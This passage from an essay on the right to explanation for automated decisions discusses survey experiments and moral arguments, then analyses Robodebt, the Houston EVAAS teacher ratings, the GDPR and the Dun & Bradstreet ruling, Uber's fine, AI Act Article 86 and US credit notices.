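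In their written comments, participants in the loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues also asked for explanations that were consistent, that they could act on, and that made clear whether more of a given factor always helped. For example, an applicant who reads that income mattered may not know whether earning more would always improve her chances. These requests are mostly for help with planning rather than with contesting a false record.

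People also have views about how much trust is appropriate. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, quotes one respondent who would never rely on AI in a legal dispute because it is not always reliable. Another warned against relying on it blindly but thought it could point out things people had overlooked. This respondent wanted to trust AI to make suggestions but not to have the last word. A single trust score from one to seven cannot record this distinction, and such a person might not want a large rise in the score.

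### Imagined appeals and real ones

It is easy to say that one would appeal, but a real appeal may require a fee, a form and several weeks of worry. A real litigant may also be angrier than someone imagining a loss. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, many of them about health, and checked whether behaviour changed too. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If appeals follow the same pattern, explanations will change the number of real appeals by less than a survey suggests. Appeals may not follow it, because a missed deadline can stop even a determined person.

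We have very little evidence from real cases to compare with the surveys. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected an individual whose case it had sorted, advised on or decided. Evaluations relied instead on the systems' operators to report how much time they saved and how satisfied they were. A court could therefore have plenty of evidence that its staff liked a program without any evidence on whether litigants had given up good cases because of it.

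An experiment could get closer to real conduct without putting anyone's livelihood at risk. Researchers could pay people for a task, have software refuse some of them a bonus, and plant an error in half of the refused records. Each person would know what work she had done. She could spend a few minutes on an appeal, and would receive the bonus if the refusal was wrong. The researchers could give people no explanation, an empty one, a general one or their own record, and compare how often each group appealed against mistaken and correct refusals. The results would show whether an explanation helps people tell a wrong decision from a correct one. They would not show how many litigants would appeal, because a bonus is much less important than a home or a prison sentence.

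### Which moral premises the experiments can test

Kim and Routledge hold that a firm's readiness to explain itself assures people that they can trust it in a way that nothing else can. As a claim about psychology, this looks doubtful, because other procedures have similar effects. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human judges. Making decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap, but so did giving litigants a hearing before the AI judge. Kim and Routledge could reply that their claim is about which assurances make trust reasonable, and that a hearing before a careless judge might make people feel better without giving them any reason to trust the court. To test that reply, an experiment would have to measure whether people's trust was well placed.

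The Dublin researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust to people's sense that the court respected them. This fits the relational theories of fair procedure that Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss. The percentage may be too high, because participants in surveys like this rate both respect and trust, and someone in a generous mood may rate both highly. Chen and colleagues found, by contrast, that the advantage people saw in human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about how accurate and thorough those judges were. Both results could be right, since an explanation might show respect even if people prefer human judges because they expect them to make fewer mistakes.

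Neither result shows what respect requires. If an empty explanation made litigants feel as respected as a true one, a court that used it would be exploiting that feeling and would deserve no more trust than before.

Vredenburgh's argument depends more on the evidence, because it assumes that explanations work better than the alternatives. If experiments repeatedly showed that explanations discouraged people from appealing against wrong decisions, while free advice without an explanation encouraged them, an institution might become more accountable by paying for advisers. The interest in correcting mistakes would matter as much, but it would support a right to advice rather than to an explanation. Explanations might still be necessary for the other abilities in Vredenburgh's account, such as planning around the rules.

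Experiments can measure how important people think such an interest is, but not how important it actually is. In *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022) showed 2,864 people in the UK different versions of an AI system that supports decisions in criminal courts. The versions varied in how openly available the code was, how much authority the system had, and how it made the trade-off between avoiding discrimination and making better-informed judgments. The answers can help a government predict which system the public would accept.

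But Vredenburgh's test does not add up different people's complaints, so a defendant might still have a claim to see the evidence against him even if most of the public preferred a faster trial.

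## Cases, courts and regulators

### Robodebt

In mid-2015, the Australian government launched Robodebt, a scheme to find welfare fraud and overpayments. Software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with their tax records, and the government demanded money from those it seemed to have overpaid. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

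Most of the false debts came from a calculation called income averaging. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights. She earns $2,000 in each fortnight that she works. In the other 13 she earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully reports that she has no income. Averaging divides the annual total by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. (Vredenburgh also discusses this error, though a preprint of the paper gives the year only 24 fortnights.)

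Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The woman was entitled to the full $500 in each fortnight without work. Earnings of $1,000 would have reduced it by $400, so the software calculates that she owes 13 × $400, or $5,200, when she owes nothing. The calculation would have been accurate for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but according to an article on Austaxpolicy, many benefit recipients do not have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

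A person who knew that the agency had divided her annual income by 26 could have seen from her own payslips that the result was wrong, without understanding machine learning. This supports Vredenburgh's point about high-level rules, but some people never learned even the rule. Ms Masterton sued over her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. She later told the public inquiry into the scheme that she still did not know how or why the government had raised the debt, The New Daily reports.

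Many other people knew about the method, but this was not enough to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, told the ANU Reporter that he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly have done it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that several oversight bodies held inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly struck down the use of averaging. The government still continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. SBS reports that the Federal Court found the method unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt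 based on averaging to zero.

Knowing the method helped the people who won at the tribunal, but a ruling that cancels one person's debt does not by itself make an agency stop using the same calculation on everyone else. The amounts at stake also discouraged individual lawsuits, since the government recovered about $2,000 per person on average, less than many people would have to pay a lawyer. Masterton told the inquiry that she went to court instead of using Centrelink's complaints process because she wanted to prove on a larger scale that the debts were unlawful.

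The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging "a patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She called the whole scheme "neither fair nor legal", a verdict Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day of publication. If every debt notice had accurately explained averaging, many more people would probably have objected. The scheme would still have been unlawful, however, and people who had lost their old payslips might still have been unable to prove their case.

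### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston's public schools could not have checked the calculation behind their ratings, even with perfect records. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of them using EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the average progress of students across Texas. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and the district used the final figure to put the teacher in one of five categories.

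A figure below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. Suppose the standard error is 1.5 points, and one teacher's students fall 2.98 points short of the average while another's fall 3.02 points short. The teachers' figures are −1.99 and −2.01, so only the second is in the lowest category. An expert for the teachers said such a difference meant nothing, but it could greatly affect a teacher's career. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether it met that goal.

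The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), considered whether teachers had a fair chance to challenge their scores, as the US constitution requires before a public body takes away a legally protected job. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the school district, which never audited the scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had.

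The scores also depended on one another. Suppose three classes improve by 8, 10 and 12 points, an average of 10. If a clerk enters the 12 as 18, the average rises to 12, and the teacher whose class improved by 8 points appears to be 4 points below average instead of 2. She could check all her own students' records and not find the mistake. Across a whole state, one such error would usually have a tiny effect, but even that can move a teacher's score from −1.99 to −2.01. The district told teachers that it would not correct one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

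The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. They could not have the samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. An appeals court held that they should have had that opportunity, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston court thought that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. The district had given them an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them, but none of this would reveal an error in the calculation.

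The district replied that the constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by publishing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but held that the district could not violate teachers' rights to protect those secrets. If a public body cannot both use a secret algorithm and give people a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret.

The court only allowed the teachers' claim about fair procedure to go to trial. It dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. It said the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". It also held that the policy was not too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over low scores and had a general idea of how the program worked.

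Under the court's reasoning, a teacher may be entitled to find out whether the program calculated her score correctly, but not to be judged by a good measure of her teaching. This protects part of what Vredenburgh calls accountability. It does little for representation, because teachers who thought test results were a poor measure would have had to persuade the school board.

Even the protection for accountability depends on how much a score influences the decision. The opinion mentions *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computerised risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Houston's lawyers similarly argued that EVAAS was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe them because the district had targets for removing teachers with low scores. The argument might have worked better for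 an institution that had not put its targets in writing.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The constitutional rule in Houston binds only public bodies, whereas the GDPR also covers private companies. Article 22 generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

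This list does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, does mention one, but recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that lawmakers had deliberately left explanations out of the binding text, citing an earlier European Parliament proposal to include them. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. But Wachter and colleagues read these articles as requiring a general account of how a system works and what consequences to expect, which a company could give before deciding anything. They concluded that people had a limited right to be informed but no right to an explanation of a particular decision.

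Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, which at a minimum means helping her exercise her rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated from explaining its decisions. Their doubt is plausible for a rule as simple as the bank's, but not for a very complex model.

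### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

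An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, found that the company had complied, even though the company had sent her nothing more. CK went back to court, and the Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice what information the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. It reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to properly exercise their Article 22 right to contest it. It used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it did not have to treat the recital as binding.

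The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards, but the court rejected their conclusion that people can demand only general information about the system. A company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. It must do this even if the system is complex. It does not have to publish its algorithm, and the court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation.

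The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a refusal letter that gives a sensible justification unconnected with how the model worked. In the terms used earlier, the explanation has to be faithful but need not be normative. Dun & Bradstreet might have to tell CK that her address lowered her score, but the ruling does not require it to argue that an address is a fair basis for refusing her a phone.

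The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. As the earlier loan example showed, such an explanation might not reveal an error in her file, but Article 15 separately gives people access to their data so that they can check it.

Deciding who should check that the explanation was true was harder. The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data Dun & Bradstreet had used about her, the formula, and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same method over twelve months, so that CK could tell whether it was treating her consistently. But such a list would contain other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret.

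The Court of Justice held that a company that objects on these grounds must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, but the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, the court held. The Houston court had left SAS's secrets protected and questioned the policy that relied on them. The European approach lets the company keep using its system and lets someone independent examine it, though CK may still have to rely on that person's account of what the secret part contains.

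The right covers only decisions within Article 22, so an application may fall outside the rule if a loan officer seriously considers it. A scoring company cannot avoid the rule as easily by leaving the refusal to its clients. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer somebody a contract.

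CK's case also illustrates why Vredenburgh wants people to have free experts. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Later applicants may find it easier, since the Court has answered the main legal question. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and that in April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority consulted the public on draft guidance about explanations.

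### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

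The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch authority's findings on incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it flagged them for suspected fraud or customers rated them too low, and permanently if their ratings stayed low. No human assessed these decisions, and drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. It also found that Uber had since stopped both violations.

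Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber as telling the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The company said it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. It also says it no longer deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). No court had given a final judgment by October 2026, and the courts may reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies were challenging, or had overturned, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines that regulators had announced under the GDPR.

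The drivers' main complaint would have remained even if Uber had explained every deactivation. Uber treated an unnecessary detour as a sign of fraud, because a driver might take one to raise the fare. Suppose a driver takes a long route because the police have closed a bridge. With an explanation, he would know to send proof of the closure, but he would have lost several days' pay by the time somebody read it. A person who reviewed the case before the deactivation might have noticed the closure and left his account alone.

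In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority said that human assessors must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when necessary, PPC Land reports. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under that proposal, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

Information still mattered in this case, because drivers could hardly object to a lack of human review unless they knew about it. In *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from platforms, attributes the outcome to its own work. It says its research revealed that the deactivations were automatic. The group has an interest in claiming credit, but its account is plausible. A group can find out whether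 a person was involved by comparing many drivers' records, whereas a single driver sees only that his own account has stopped working.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a more explicit right to an explanation than the GDPR. Article 86 applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, including systems for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants, dismissing workers and deciding who gets public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using the system. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

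Article 86 can apply even when the decision is not fully automated. If a bank's loan officer decides on a loan after reading a score, Article 86 can apply where Article 22 of the GDPR would not. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it excludes systems that run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. EU or national law can make further exceptions.

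It is less clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

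Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment appears not to change its wording, so read literally, the article has applied since August 2026. However, it gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the sections that lawmakers postponed. A bank could argue that none of its systems will count as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to delay it. Until a court or the Commission settles this, someone who wants an explanation from a lender would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

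### American credit notices

Since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

The reasons can be few and very brief. The official commentary on the Act's main regulation says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if she cannot tell from it whether she moved too recently.

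Lenders also have some freedom to choose which reasons to give. The commentary allows them to compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Under the bank's rule described earlier, applicants start with 60 points, gain 5 for each year in their present job, lose 20 for each recent missed payment, and need 70 to pass. An applicant with one year in her job and one missed payment scores 45.

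| | Points gained or lost for years in job | Points gained or lost for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | +5 | −20 |
| Average of all applicants | +30 | −10 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | +15 | −5 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points behind on employment and 10 behind on missed payments, so her short time in the job is the main reason. Compared with those who barely passed, she is 10 points behind on employment and 15 behind on missed payments, so the missed payment is the main reason. The order doesn't matter much if the bank lists both reasons, because she will notice either way if the missed payment is somebody else's. But in a model with fifty factors, the false entry might rank fifth, and a notice with four reasons would leave it out.

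A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. She may then find the false payment even if the notice does not mention it. The American rules therefore resemble Article 15 as the Court of Justice interpreted it, combining a short explanation with access to the data, though the American explanation can be much less detailed.

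### Which moral arguments the rules fit

Most of these rules are best understood as protecting what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of an explanation under Article 15 is to let people respond to a decision and contest it. American credit notices help applicants correct errors and plan their next application. They also serve the public's interest in preventing discrimination, because lenders that must give their reasons will find it harder to hide illegal ones. Article 86 seems to have a similar purpose, and its focus on significant effects fits Vredenburgh's view that the right depends on the stakes.

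Consent explains less of these legal duties. It fits the duty in Article 13 to tell people about automated decisions when an organisation collects their data, which is one of the duties the Dutch authority says Uber neglected. Kim and Routledge could also cite Article 22, which requires safeguards where a company relies on a person's explicit consent, but it requires the same safeguards where the company relies on a contract. Article 86 and the American notices do not mention consent. A rejected applicant can demand the reasons for the decision whether or not she agreed to the use of a scoring model.

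The argument from public authority fits the Houston ruling and Robodebt. The Houston court asked whether a public body had given teachers a fair chance to defend themselves, which is part of what Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. In Australia, the government lacked legal authority for the debts it claimed. The minister Bill Shorten, quoted in The New Daily, said this breached the trust on which citizens give the government some of their power. That objection would hold even if every notice had explained averaging perfectly.

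The ban in Article 22 doesn't fit any of the arguments for a right to know particularly well. It gives people a right concerning how an organisation makes decisions, and the organisation could comply by having a human decide and giving no explanation.

None of these rules clearly requires a private company to tell an applicant it refuses why its criteria are fair, although Vredenburgh thinks the applicant needs to know this to criticise them. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her also has to work out for herself why it should not have, or look for a law that forbids using it.

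### What chosen cases can and cannot show

Robodebt, EVAAS and Uber's software became well known because something seemed to have gone badly wrong and people backed by lawyers or organisations complained. Such cases are a poor guide to how often automated systems fail. Suppose a country has 1,000 systems, 50 of them seriously faulty, and people sue over 10 of the faulty systems and 2 of the others. In the court reports, 10 of 12 systems, or 83 per cent, would be faulty, although the true share is 5 per cent, and the other 40 faulty systems would not appear at all.

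A lack of complaints does not show that a system works well. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Dutch regulators also imposed fines in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023.

These cases also make it hard to tell what disclosure or enforcement changed. Houston says it ended its contract with SAS in 2016, a year before the ruling. In 2022, Uber stopped the conduct for which the Dutch authority fined it four years later. Both may have changed because of the complaints or for other reasons, and no comparable school district or platform shows what would have happened without a complaint.

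These cases show what can happen, but not how common it is. In Robodebt, a government kept using a simple and widely criticised method for about three years, so publicity does not always stop a bad rule quickly. In Houston, an employer relied on a score that neither it nor its employees could check.

By inspecting systems at random instead of waiting for complaints, regulators could estimate how many automated refusals contain errors and how often the explanations people received would have revealed them. The Dutch authority, for example, could choose 200 lenders, employers and platforms by lot and review 50 refusals at each. The GDPR already allows regulators to obtain all the personal data and other information they need from the organisations they supervise.
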